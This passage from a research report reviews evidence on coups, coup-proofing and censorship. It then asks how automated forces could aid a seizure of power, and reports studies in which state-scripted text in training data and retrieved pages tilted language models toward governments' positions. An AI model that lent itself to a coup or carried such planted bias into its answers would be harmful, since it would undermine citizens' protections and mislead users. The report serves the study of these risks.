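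Coup risk also varies among autocracies. In *Causes and Triggers of Coups d'état*, Hiroi and Omori (2013) studied 152 countries using event history analysis, which models the time until an event and allows for repeated events in the same country. They found that regimes neither clearly democratic nor clearly autocratic were the most vulnerable. These mixed regimes had a higher underlying risk, and events that can trigger a coup affected them more. Very autocratic regimes were much safer. Cebotari and colleagues found the same pattern worldwide but not in sub-Saharan Africa, where coups generally happened under the most autocratic governments.

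If that hump is real, a country's risk of a coup can rise as it becomes more democratic. In a student project described in LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup*, stronger judicial constraints on the executive also went with a higher risk of a coup across 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. The students suggest that ruling groups often use courts as weapons. Another possibility is that mixed regimes have both stronger courts and more coups than dictatorships do, without the courts causing the coups. Military influence in government was the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next variable. An index of institutional strength that averages courts, legislatures and armed forces could easily obscure how differently each relates to coup risk.

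### Which factors predict a coup

Cebotari and colleagues also trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, on data from 192 countries from 1970 to 2019. The model used 55 facts about a country in one year to predict whether it would have a coup the next year. The most important predictors included a young population, a recent coup, low income, weak growth, conflict and a low level of democracy.

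Many of the effects level off:

- Higher income stopped reducing the risk above roughly $2,500 per person, adjusted for differences in prices.
- Having had a coup kept the risk high for a long time. The probability dropped significantly only after some 23 years without another one.
- Faster growth helped up to about 5–6% a year. In a separate comparison, growth one year before a coup was more than one percentage point lower than in quiet times, and about two points lower in low-income countries.

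The $2,500 threshold is far below the income of any country that hosts frontier AI developers, so this model gives no reason to think that the United States' higher income makes it safer than China. Present-day democracy scores also leave out coup history. Argentina and the United States have similar scores on the Liberal Democracy Index, but Argentina has had 20 coups since 1950, more than any country except Bolivia.

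For this report's question, the most useful result is that a recession or a burst of inflation raised the predicted risk of a coup much more where incomes were low, inequality was high or governance was weak, and barely changed it where these fundamentals were strong. One would expect this pattern from the distinction between hazard and vulnerability, and here it appears in data on a political catastrophe rather than a natural one.

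The model also predicted coups in years outside the data used to build it. Of the ten countries that had coups from 2020 to 2022, all but Myanmar were among the 25 it rated most at risk. Given one case that led to a coup and one that did not, it would rate the first as riskier about 88% of the time. Cebotari and colleagues acknowledge that good prediction is not evidence of cause. Raising a country's income to $2,500 might not reduce its risk of a coup if poverty is only a sign of a weak state.

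Rich democracies have had so few coup attempts that their record shows very little about the risk. Suppose 30 of them each went 70 years without an attempt. With no events in 2,100 country-years, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper end of the 95% confidence range at 3 divided by 2,100, or 0.14% a year. That is at most about one attempt every 700 years in any one country, but it could still mean one every 23 years or so across all 30. The calculation also assumes that the future will work like the past, which AI puts in doubt.

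### How rulers coup-proof their regimes

Coup-proofing is what rulers do to make a coup against them less likely to be tried or to succeed. *Coup-proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) described how it worked in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, and identified five policies.

1. Rulers exploit special loyalties, for instance by giving sensitive posts to people tied to them by family, tribe or sect.
2. They build a parallel military beside the regular one, such as the Saudi National Guard or Iraq's Republican Guard.
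3. They set up several internal security agencies, which watch the army and one another.
4. They encourage technical expertise in the regular military.
5. They pay for all this properly, since an unpaid guard is a danger in itself.

Coup-proofing weakens the army, because money and talent go into protecting the ruler. Powell (2017) adds that the forces protecting the ruler are of little use against a rebellion if the ruler is afraid to send them away from the capital. Later events fit this fairly well. No coup has toppled any of the three regimes since Quinlivan wrote, but a foreign invasion destroyed the Iraqi regime in 2003 and rebels overthrew the Syrian one in December 2024.

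The survival of three regimes doesn't show that coup-proofing works, because dozens of other rulers may have done the same things and fallen. To test whether it works, a researcher needs data on rulers who tried coup-proofing and lost power as well as those who kept it.

### What De Bruin found about counterbalancing

Erica De Bruin, a political scientist at Hamilton College, collected such data on counterbalancing, the second of Quinlivan's policies, in which rulers set up armed forces outside the regular military's command, such as presidential guards, militarised police or militias. Her dataset, which she described in *6+1 Questions* (2021), draws on more than 2,200 documents and other sources and covers security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. It records who supervises each force, how it is staffed and equipped, and where it is deployed, so that forces such as traffic police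 are not counted as rivals to the army.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined cross-national data with 16 case studies and reported that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, but that counterbalancing was not associated with fewer attempts. She also reported that creating a new security force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

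A policy that provokes more coup attempts can still leave a ruler safer. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attempt is 10% a year and half of all attempts succeed, so the yearly risk of losing power is 5%. A new guard provokes the army and raises the chance of an attempt to 15% in its first year, but cuts the success rate to 30%. The ruler's risk is then 4.5% in that year and 3% a year once the chance of an attempt returns to 10%.

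De Bruin's 2020 book on preventing coups uses 16 coup attempts to examine why attempts fail. A counterweight, such as a presidential guard, could make a coup harder to plan, since officers from separate forces rarely meet and cannot easily sound each other out. Or it could give some soldiers a reason to resist, since members of the guard can expect the new rulers to disband or demote them and have little reason to trust promises made during a coup. According to The Strategy Bridge's review of the book, *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, 12 of the 16 attempts failed, and resistance explained the outcomes much better than planning problems did.

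The review also reports that new popular militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the next year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. An armed counterweight also made coup attempts more likely to turn into civil war. The book contrasts a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one in 1965 that led to war.

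Guards may also help by physically protecting the leader. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied the fate of leaders in coups from 1950 to 2017. Coups were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, and presidential guards seem to make capture less likely.

### Reasons to doubt the statistics

The link between new forces and new coup attempts could also arise because rulers who fear a coup set up guards, and their fears are often justified. According to the review, De Bruin concedes that the data cannot rule this out.

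Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, gives the rival explanation some support. Kyzym argues that dictators can counterbalance most safely just after a failed coup, and tested this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in counterbalancing in countries that had a failed coup with the change over the same period in countries that did not. Counterbalancing rose moderately after failed coups, with Sierra Leone and Turkey as examples. A recent coup is also one of the best predictors of another, so a failed attempt could lead to both a new guard and the next attempt, without the guard causing that attempt.

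However, this explanation cannot easily account for De Bruin's result on success. If only rulers in serious danger counterbalance, coup attempts against them should succeed more often, but they succeed less often. The result on success is therefore the more reliable of the two.

Studies that measure counterbalancing in other ways have reached different results, several of which Jin (2024) lists in *Coup-proofing*. One found that the number of effective ground combat organisations had no significant relation to either coup attempts or their outcomes, whereas paramilitary forces reduced both attempts and success. Another found that the risk fell as military power was divided, up to the point of two equally strong organisations, and rose with further division. In a short comment on De Bruin's book, the economist Gutmann was "unimpressed" by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, which agrees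 with De Bruin, but wanted to see whether the result on coup success would hold with other measures.

Who is plotting the coup probably matters too. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre found in *Coup leaders* (2026) that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020, and that high-ranking officers were the largest group. Generals and captains face different obstacles, and Albrecht and Eibl (2018) concluded from data on the Middle East and North Africa that the best way to prevent a coup depends on which of them leads it.

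Jin combines several indicators rather than relying on one, using item response theory. This method from educational testing estimates a pupil's ability from many exam answers, and also estimates from the data how informative each question is. Jin used it to estimate coup-proofing in 76 countries between 1965 and 2005, from indicators that include the number of security forces, civilians in cabinet posts, purges of officers and cuts in military spending. The scores vary a lot between countries and regimes and over time.

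Researchers disagree about whether the last of those indicators is coup-proofing at all. Jin counts cuts in military spending as coup-proofing because they leave plotters with fewer resources, while Quinlivan counts generous funding. Cebotari and colleagues found that increases in military spending went with a lower risk of a coup, especially after 2000, and cuts with a higher one. It is probably too early to add "coup-proofing" to an AI threat model as a single number.

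### Coups as coordination games

De Bruin explains soldiers' resistance by what they expect to happen after a coup, but what they expect to happen during it matters just as much. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued, partly from interviews with people involved in Ghana's coups, that a coup is a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the others do. Most officers care less about who governs than about avoiding a civil war and not ending up on the losing side. So each tries to guess what the rest will do, and the plotters try to make success look inevitable, which is why they used to seize radio stations.

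A little algebra shows how sharp the tipping point can be. Let *p* be an officer's estimate that the coup will succeed. Backing a coup that fails costs the officer *L*, and resisting one that succeeds costs *R*. The officer does better by backing the coup if (1 − *p*)*L* < *pR*, which means

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *R*)

If backing a failed coup is as bad for officers as opposing a successful one, they will join when they think the coup has more than a 50% chance of success. A convincing broadcast that the coup has succeeded, if it raises everyone's estimate from 40% to 60%, would then bring the whole army over and make the announcement true. Another station still on the air can have the opposite effect by reporting that most units have not moved.

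Counterbalancing raises the threshold for a member of the presidential guard, who loses *D* if the coup succeeds, even if he helped it, because the new rulers will disband the guard. The threshold becomes *L* / (*L* + *R* − *D*). With *L* and *R* both at 1, it rises from 0.5 to 0.67 when *D* is 0.5, and to 0.91 when *D* is 0.9. An officer who gives the coup a 60% chance of success would join it if he served in the regular army but fight it if he served in the guard.

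Rulers also face the guardianship dilemma. An army strong enough to defend a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow one, and keeping the army weak reduces that danger but leaves the ruler unprotected. McMahon and Slantchev, who modelled the dilemma in 2015, argue that it is less severe than it sounds, because a general who takes power must then face the same enemy, so a serious threat makes a coup less attractive. Paine later pointed out that soldiers can be disloyal either by seizing power themselves or by standing aside when a crowd or a rebel army tries to remove the ruler.

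### South Korea, December 2024

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on live television. A military decree banned political activity, including parliament's, and put the media under military control. South Korea is a rich democracy with a professional army, so anyone relying on the statistics would have expected no trouble there. Yoon was also the sitting president, so his declaration was not a coup by Powell and Thyne's definition.

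The constitution lets a majority of parliament's 300 members require the president to lift martial law, so 151 of them had to meet before soldiers could stop them. Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defense Command held up the special forces' helicopters for around 40 minutes because their request to enter restricted airspace gave no clear purpose. The first troops landed about 80 minutes after the broadcast. By then lawmakers were climbing the fences to get past the police, and crowds had gathered outside.

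Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon had phoned with an order to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Kwak did not carry out the order, which Yoon denied giving. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he received a similar order and that he told follow-up troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the intelligence service, testified that he refused to help track down politicians for arrest.

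At about 1 a.m., two and a half hours after the broadcast, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to end it around 4:30. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it attributed the quick outcome to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

Hardly anyone mutinied, but a colonel asked for paperwork, some units moved slowly, and a general did not pass on an order. Each of these acts was far less risky than open refusal, and together they gave parliament enough time to act. The simple model of cooperation, in which each person either joins a plot or refuses, leaves out this kind of resistance.

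### Which of these defences would survive automation

No coup in these datasets involved AI, so we can judge whether a defence would work with automated forces only by asking why it has worked in the past and whether that reason would still apply.

Counterbalancing, the defence with the best evidence behind it, depends on careers. A presidential guard fights because its members expect to lose their jobs or worse if the coup succeeds. A robot has no career to lose, so it has no *D* in the formula. A second automated force would stop a coup only if someone had designed or ordered it to, and only if the plotters could not gain control of both forces. Counterbalancing could still work if the two forces had different suppliers, command systems and people in charge. But two forces that run on the same model might act together, even though they would count as separate forces in De Bruin's data.

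Automated units have no coordination problem because they do not need to guess what the others will do, but the human soldiers outside the automated force still do. Suppose 5% of an army is robots that will certainly obey the plotters. The robots cannot hold a country, but if they can take the main government buildings, they might raise the other soldiers' estimate of the coup's chance of success from 35% to 55%. If backing the losing side is equally bad whichever side loses, that is enough to make all of them join. So automation could help plotters long before it replaces most of the army, by making an early success more believable.

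Automated forces loyal only to the ruler would come close to solving the guardianship dilemma, because they would be strong enough to defeat outsiders and would have no ambitions of their own. The threat would instead come from whoever trains, updates and repairs them, and a supplier's engineers are harder for a ruler to watch than generals. Paine's second kind of disloyalty, in which soldiers stand aside, might disappear altogether, because a machine would stand aside only if someone had built it to. Crowds would then lose what has often been their last protection.

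Software might reproduce only some of the Korean delays. It could enforce an airspace rule at least as strictly as a colonel did, provided that the president could not override it. The soldiers' slow marching has no obvious equivalent, because nobody asks for a system that carries out commands slowly when they seem wrong. AI trained to refuse illegal orders would have to decide whether an order was legal while the helicopters waited, a question that took the Constitutional Court four months. The soldiers could act on a suspicion that something was wrong without first deciding whether the order was legal.

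Two of Quinlivan's other policies, on money and on internal security agencies, would change as well. The LSE students think economic trouble leads to coups mainly when a government can no longer pay its army, and robots don't need wages. The agencies would need fewer informers if AI did the surveillance.

In the data, Niger has a higher coup risk than Norway partly because its soldiers have more grievances, such as poor pay, purges and a rival guard with better equipment. If automated forces replaced soldiers, that source of risk would shrink in Niger but hardly change in Norway, where it was already small. Norway might instead lose a protection it takes for granted, which is that officers would refuse to take part in a coup. A forecast based on past coups could then be too high for Niger and too low for Norway.

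### Safer rulers are not always safer countries

Coup-proofing protects whoever holds office. Very autocratic regimes have few coups partly because they are good at preventing them, so a low number of coups can reflect either strong institutions or an entrenched dictator. These call for opposite forecasts of power concentration. Even a failed coup can help a ruler. De Bruin notes that after the 2016 attempt in Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan purged the armed forces and the civil service, arrested opponents and shut down news organisations.

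A force that answers only to the leader also removes an obstacle to an executive coup, since the leader no longer needs the regular army's consent. De Bruin's evidence is of little help in judging how this would work in a country such as the United States, because the book covers traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them. De Bruin has written that the book might have discussed the difference more.

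A leader's own guard can delay his arrest, as a small example from South Korea shows. On 3 January 2025, investigators came to arrest Yoon, whom parliament had already impeached. The Presidential Security Service blocked them for more than five hours, and they left. They returned on 15 January with a much larger police force. This time most of the guards did not resist, and the investigators took Yoon into custody that morning.

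## What studies of censorship, press freedom and internet access show

Martial law in South Korea ended too quickly for anyone to learn whether controlling the media would have helped President Yoon. Other governments have controlled information for years, but comparing them with governments that don't is unreliable, because the countries also differ in wealth, policing and much else. The most useful studies look at places where some people gained or lost access to information while others did not, preferably for reasons that had little to do with politics.

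### Mobile internet and confidence in government

One such change was the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks on which people could browse freely and watch video. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2019), Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya matched maps of 3G coverage with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They compared how opinions changed in regions where coverage grew quickly and those where it grew slowly.

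Over the decade, 39% of the population in an average region gained access to 3G. Guriev and colleagues estimate that this lowered the share of people with confidence in their national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and raised the share who thought the government was corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77%.

Phone companies choose where to build masts, so coverage might have grown fastest where governments were already losing support. To rule this out, Guriev and colleagues looked at differences in coverage caused by lightning, which damages mobile equipment and makes networks more expensive to run. 3G spread more slowly in stormy regions, especially in poor countries. These differences should have little to do with politics, yet places with more coverage still had lower approval of government. In poorer countries, the estimated effect was about 2.5 times as large as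 in the simple comparison.

Other checks also suggest that 3G coverage lowered approval. Where coverage jumped within a single year, approval had not been falling before but fell straight afterwards. The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but hardly any internet, had no such effect. 3G also did not change people's confidence in the local police, whom they can judge without going online.

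The average conceals large differences between countries.

| Conditions in the country | Effect of more 3G on approval of the government |
|---|---|
| Internet uncensored, newspapers and television relatively free | Fall, though significant only on combined measures of approval |
| Internet uncensored, newspapers and television more tightly controlled | Larger fall |
| Internet censored | None |
| Among the eight least corrupt countries | Rise |

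3G also brought people online in countries that censor the internet, but their opinion of the government did not change. The effect of 3G on opinion therefore evidently depended on what people could read once connected. Internet use, as estimated by the ITU, could rise by the same amount in two countries and have quite different political effects.

3G had a larger effect where the government controlled newspapers and television, presumably because people there had no other independent source of news. A free press and an open internet seem to be partial substitutes. If so, a government that already controls the newspapers has the most to gain from censoring the internet. Every country in the sample that censored the internet also had above-median control of the press, so the data include no example of a censored internet alongside a free press.

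The eight least corrupt countries were Denmark, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Guriev and colleagues suggest that people there may have found their government better than they had expected, perhaps after reading about worse ones abroad. The positive effect remains when the group is expanded to the 13 least corrupt countries, but disappears when the 14th, the United States, is added.

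People can lose confidence in a government because they learn the truth about it or because someone lies to them. There is good evidence for the first. Perceptions of corruption rose more in regions with 3G than in regions without it after a corruption scandal broke, and also after the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies. Guriev and colleagues had no comparable data on false news, though they describe how Jair Bolsonaro's campaign spread false stories through WhatsApp in Brazil's 2018 election.

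Their results for Europe suggest that accurate information is only part of the explanation. Across 102 parliamentary elections in 33 democracies, a decade of 3G expansion reduced the incumbent party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6. Nonpopulist opposition parties gained nothing, although news of a corrupt government ought to have helped them too. Mobile internet may therefore make it harder for a sitting leader to hide abuses but easier for an anti-establishment outsider to win office. This is a mixed result for the risk of democratic backsliding, which begins with an election victory.

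### Phones and protest in Africa

Lower approval threatens a ruler only if people act on it. Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, combined maps of mobile coverage across Africa from 1998 to 2012 with records of where protests happened and surveys of who took part. Phones helped people to mobilise, but only during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about and less to lose by joining in. A study covering only years of steady growth would have missed this effect.

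Most of these phones ran on 2G, which had no negative effect on government approval in the worldwide study. Guriev and colleagues see no contradiction, because a motivated minority can organise a protest by text message, whereas changing the opinion of a majority that isn't looking for political news seems to have taken photographs and video. They also cite a study finding that the spread of VK, a Russian social network, increased both protests and support for the regime.

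### Internet access and violence in Syria

Governments also use the internet to find their opponents. When the Syrian uprising began in 2011, the country's internet depended mainly on one state-owned provider, so the government could monitor traffic or cut it off largely at will. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) compared internet access across the country with the regime's use of violence, and found that the violence was more targeted where people had access and more often indiscriminate where the government restricted it.

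Gohdes explains this as a trade-off. Cutting internet access makes it harder for the opposition to organise, but it also deprives the security services of the messages and contacts they use to identify people to arrest or kill. Online surveillance mattered most in areas the regime did not fully control, because elsewhere it could rely on its own people on the ground.

The evidence of causation is weaker here than in the 3G study, because the Syrian government decided when and where to cut the network. Large shutdowns coincided with planned military offensives, according to Gohdes's 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief. Those offensives would presumably have been violent anyway, so not all the extra deaths can be attributed to the shutdowns. Iran's shutdown of November 2019 also accompanied a crackdown and was meant partly to hide what the security forces were doing. Worldwide, nationwide outages are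 associated with higher levels of state repression.

A government can cut the network more easily when fewer companies connect the country to the outside world. A 2012 estimate in the same brief put 132 countries at severe or significant risk of a shutdown because they had too few such companies. Years later, Iran's traffic still passed through two gateways, even though its domestic network had grown a great deal. The number of gateways may therefore be worth adding to the ITU's figures in a threat model.

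Gohdes also points out that online surveillance does not require years of recruiting trustworthy informers, so in the earlier model of a plot, it reduces the number of people a ruler needs. The same increase in connectivity can therefore make a seizure of power harder in a country where people use it to learn about their government and organise, and easier in one where the government uses it to identify the organisers first. Averaging the two countries would produce a small effect that is accurate for neither.

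### Why free access changed little in Beijing

The 3G study found that access to a censored internet had no effect on approval of the government. An experiment in China tested what happens when people who have lived with censorship gain access to the uncensored internet.

For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), Chen and Yang recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a randomly chosen group 18 months of free access to tools for getting past the country's internet filters. Nearly half of this group never used the tools, and almost none of the rest spent time on the foreign news sites that the government blocks.

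Some students also received encouragement during the first four months, first through newsletters that introduced the foreign sites and then through quizzes about the news that paid small sums. Their reading of the *New York Times* Chinese edition rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford University summary. By comparison, American subscribers spend only about 12.9 minutes a week on the paper's site.

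The students kept reading after the payments stopped, and by the end about 23% of the newly exposed students were paying for access themselves. Cost probably hadn't kept them from reading earlier, since some tools were free and the rest cost at most $25 a month. Fear of punishment probably hadn't either, because a modest quiz prize would hardly have overcome it. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated how valuable the news would be. The students also trusted foreign outlets more after reading them for a while.

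The newly exposed students also reported 21% less trust in the government than other students, expected slower economic growth and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. They were no more likely to plan on protesting. Chen and Yang combined all the outcomes into one ranking and found that access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

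The news did not spread far. If one student read about a censored event, a roommate's chance of correctly answering a question about it rose by 12.7 percentage points. As a rough illustration, a student with three roommates would inform about 0.4 of them on average, and each of those would inform fewer still, so the news would stop spreading. At that rate, each person would need about eight contacts to keep it spreading. Chen and Yang could observe only roommates, so the true spread may have been wider.

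Chen and Yang used a simple model to estimate the effects on a larger scale. If many more students got free access, censorship would hold, because too few would look for sensitive news and those who did would tell too few others. If every student also got the encouragement, almost all would become informed. A government might therefore tolerate a filter that some people get around for years and still be vulnerable to anything that suddenly makes people curious. Chen and Yang mention that when China blocked Instagram in 2014, many users found ways around the block and then looked at other banned sites for the first time.

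Their model assumes that the government would not respond, but it surely would. The participants were also young, educated and living in the capital, and the experiment ended in 2017. But these students showed little interest in uncensored news, and people with less time and worse English would probably not show much more. The experiment suggests that a society where censorship has been lifted differs from one that was never censored, because the habits censorship creates can outlast it.

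### Emerging and established democracies

Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues reviewed 496 articles on digital media and politics in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (2022). The articles cover 2001 to 2021 and ten political variables, according to the Hertie School's *Are digital media bad for democracy*. The review found beneficial relationships mostly in emerging democracies and harmful ones in established democracies.

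Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues counted greater participation and wider access to news among the likely benefits. Countries' different starting points could explain part of the contrast between them. People who have had a free press and competitive elections for decades have less to gain from another source of news, but they can still lose trust in those institutions.

The split also depends on what a researcher counts as harm. A fall in trust looks bad for democracy in Denmark, but it may be an accurate judgement in a country with corrupt ministers. Guriev and colleagues could partly distinguish these cases because they had a separate measure of corruption, but the review's count of positive and negative associations across hundreds of articles cannot. Hendrix, in *Cause for concern on role of digital media in decline of democracy*, adds that far more of this research comes from the United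 States and Europe than from the rest of the world. The review is therefore reasonable evidence that regime type matters, but weak evidence about any particular country outside the West.

### State media in the text that trains chatbots

In all these studies, a government's control of information mostly affected people in its own territory. Chatbots could change this because developers train them on text from across the web, including text that governments wrote.

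Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced how this happens in six studies, five of them about China. They took about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had either scripted for newspapers or distributed through an official app, and searched for overlapping passages in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times as many as come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%.

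The makers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorised. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from ordinary Chinese web text.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights anyone can download. They trained one on articles scripted by the state, another on other state-controlled news on the same topics, and a third on a random sample of other Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese questions about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. After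 64,000 scripted articles, the model's answer had changed from calling China an autocracy to calling it a democracy.

All three kinds of text, including the random web pages, made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. A model's Chinese and English answers would therefore probably differ somewhat even if the state scripted nothing.

Commercial models showed the expected difference between languages. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose that answer about half the time.

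The sixth study bears most directly on press freedom. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, so local media probably supply much of the text in that language. They asked four models nearly 5,000 questions in those languages and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models' answers in its language were to its government. In the freest countries, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical.

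These models are now old, but Messing, one of the co-authors, repeated the main tests on current models in 2026 and found the same pattern. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and how far the local language favoured the government was −0.89. The newer models had also memorised much more of the state's wording.

Even a correlation that strong does not show how much of the difference state media cause, because countries with little press freedom have much else in common. For example, people there may avoid criticising the government online, so text that no official wrote could also favour it. The Llama experiment supports a causal link for China, but nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles their own training. Waight and colleagues say no single study settles the question, and they base their argument on all six together.

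Choosing countries with their own language makes the test cleaner but leaves out many places. In Guinea-Bissau, where the official language is Portuguese, a chatbot's answers in that language probably reflect Brazil's press more than the local press. For such countries, the press freedom score of whichever country produces most of the text in their language may be a better measure than their own score.

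### How one country's press can affect another country's users

A chatbot answering a question in Turkmen draws largely on the same text whether the user is in Berlin or Ashgabat. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media supply 8.3% of the Turkmen text in a large open training collection, 7.8% of the Belarusian and 17.8% of the Uyghur. The figure for Chinese is 0.2%, because there is so much other Chinese text. Emigrants to a country with a free press could therefore still unknowingly get part of their news from the government they left.

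Removing official websites from the training data would not solve this, because in the Chinese case only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had been copied elsewhere. The influence also crosses between languages. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama on scripted Chinese articles, its answers shifted noticeably in Japanese and somewhat less in Korean, probably because those languages share some written characters with Chinese.

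Governments reach English speakers through the news they publish in English for foreigners. Li and colleagues counted the English pages from state-owned or state-funded outlets and sorted them by whether the government controls what the outlet publishes. Controlled outlets' share of these pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. But their pages are still a tiny part of the whole collection, because state-linked outlets of both kinds make up a tiny and shrinking part of it.

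| English web text in the training collection | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked outlets, as a share of all pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets, as a share of all pages | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Editorially independent outlets, as a share of all pages | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Government-controlled outlets' share of all pages hardly grew, while the share from independent public broadcasters fell by about 90% or more. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to publishers that blocked the programs collecting web text. These publishers were mostly independent and had good reasons to protect their work, but their blocking left government-controlled outlets with a larger share of the remaining news.

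The labels account for some of the rise. Li and colleagues applied 2025 ratings to every year, and those ratings reclassified the American agency behind Voice of America from independent to controlled. With 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%. The count also excludes private newspapers, and a company that pays publishers for their archives would have a different mix of sources.

Many chatbots now look up web pages before responding, which gives state media a second way to influence their answers. Li and colleagues tested this with questions about disputed territories. When a model retrieved articles from one country's state media, its answers moved towards that country's claims. The shift was strongest with articles in English, which were written for foreign readers.

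Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, examined which news sites seven AI systems cite. The systems tended to favor state-controlled outlets when the question was in the country's own language. When outlets were grouped by owner, citations were 1.11 to 1.79 times as concentrated as ordinary web traffic. The increase was greatest in countries where many owners shared the traffic. If readers started to follow the citations, the countries with the most varied news markets would lose the most variety.

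A country's press can be free even when its news market is concentrated. Britain's news traffic is more concentrated than Turkey's because the BBC has 40% of it. But across 55 countries, journalists tend to report more pressure from owners where ownership is more concentrated (a correlation of 0.32).

A free press at home offers little protection against any of this, since most of the text comes from elsewhere and developers in the frontier states make the decisions about it. Those developers could translate every question into English before answering it, but Waight and colleagues warn that this would hide the difference between languages without removing the influence. Translation might have no effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that Messing rated the most favourable to China of nine current models in both languages.

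They also note that the mechanism works for institutions other than governments that control the press, and describe similar signs of influence from public health advice about vaccines. Any organisation that publishes a lot of free, consistently worded text could have this effect. Authoritarian governments are well placed to do it because they can pay for the text and silence anyone who contradicts it.

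### What carries over from social media to conversational AI

The effect of access depends on who controls the content, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI. 3G did not bring independent news to countries with a censored internet. Wider use of AI would not bring it either if a government decides which chatbots may operate and what they may answer.

The Beijing result is harder to extend to chatbots. Those students had to know that a foreign newspaper was worth opening, whereas a student with an uncensored chatbot could learn the same facts by asking about house prices. Chatbots might therefore overcome the lack of demand that helped censorship work. But the students who read foreign outlets also came to trust them more and domestic ones less, because they could see which outlet had published what. A chatbot that blends its sources into one neutral-sounding answer makes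 that comparison harder, and Waight and colleagues worry that this would hide the origin of propaganda. They measured only the answers, however, so they did not show whether answers that favour a government persuade readers.

The effects of 3G on approval of government may not carry over to chatbots at all. Guriev and colleagues think video made much of the difference between 3G and 2G. They note that the Arab Spring began after a video of a Tunisian street vendor setting himself on fire spread online. Another vendor had done the same a few months earlier with no political consequences, presumably because nobody filmed it. A conversation with a chatbot is private unless the user shares it.

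The privacy of chatbot conversations matters even more for protest. Phones helped African protesters by connecting people who shared a grievance, whereas a chatbot connects each user to a company. It can explain why the government is corrupt, but it doesn't show the user how many neighbours have asked the same question, which is what a hesitant protester or officer in a coordination game most needs to know. AI could therefore make a country much better informed without making it better able to resist a seizure of power.

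The Syrian evidence probably understates the surveillance problem. People tell chatbots about their worries and plans in full sentences, so a government with access to the logs would learn more than it could from a list of visited websites. It might also escape the trade-off Gohdes described, in which the Syrian regime lost intelligence whenever it cut the network. A government that kept an approved chatbot running during a shutdown, as Russia plans to do with its state messaging app, could silence its opponents and still read what people typed.

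## What persuasion experiments show about differences between countries

To test whether a chatbot's arguments change people's minds, researchers ask people their opinion on an issue, randomly assign some of them to talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then ask again. Most of these experiments have taken place in the United States and Britain.

### AI against debate champions and canvassers

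*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The researchers were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

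| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

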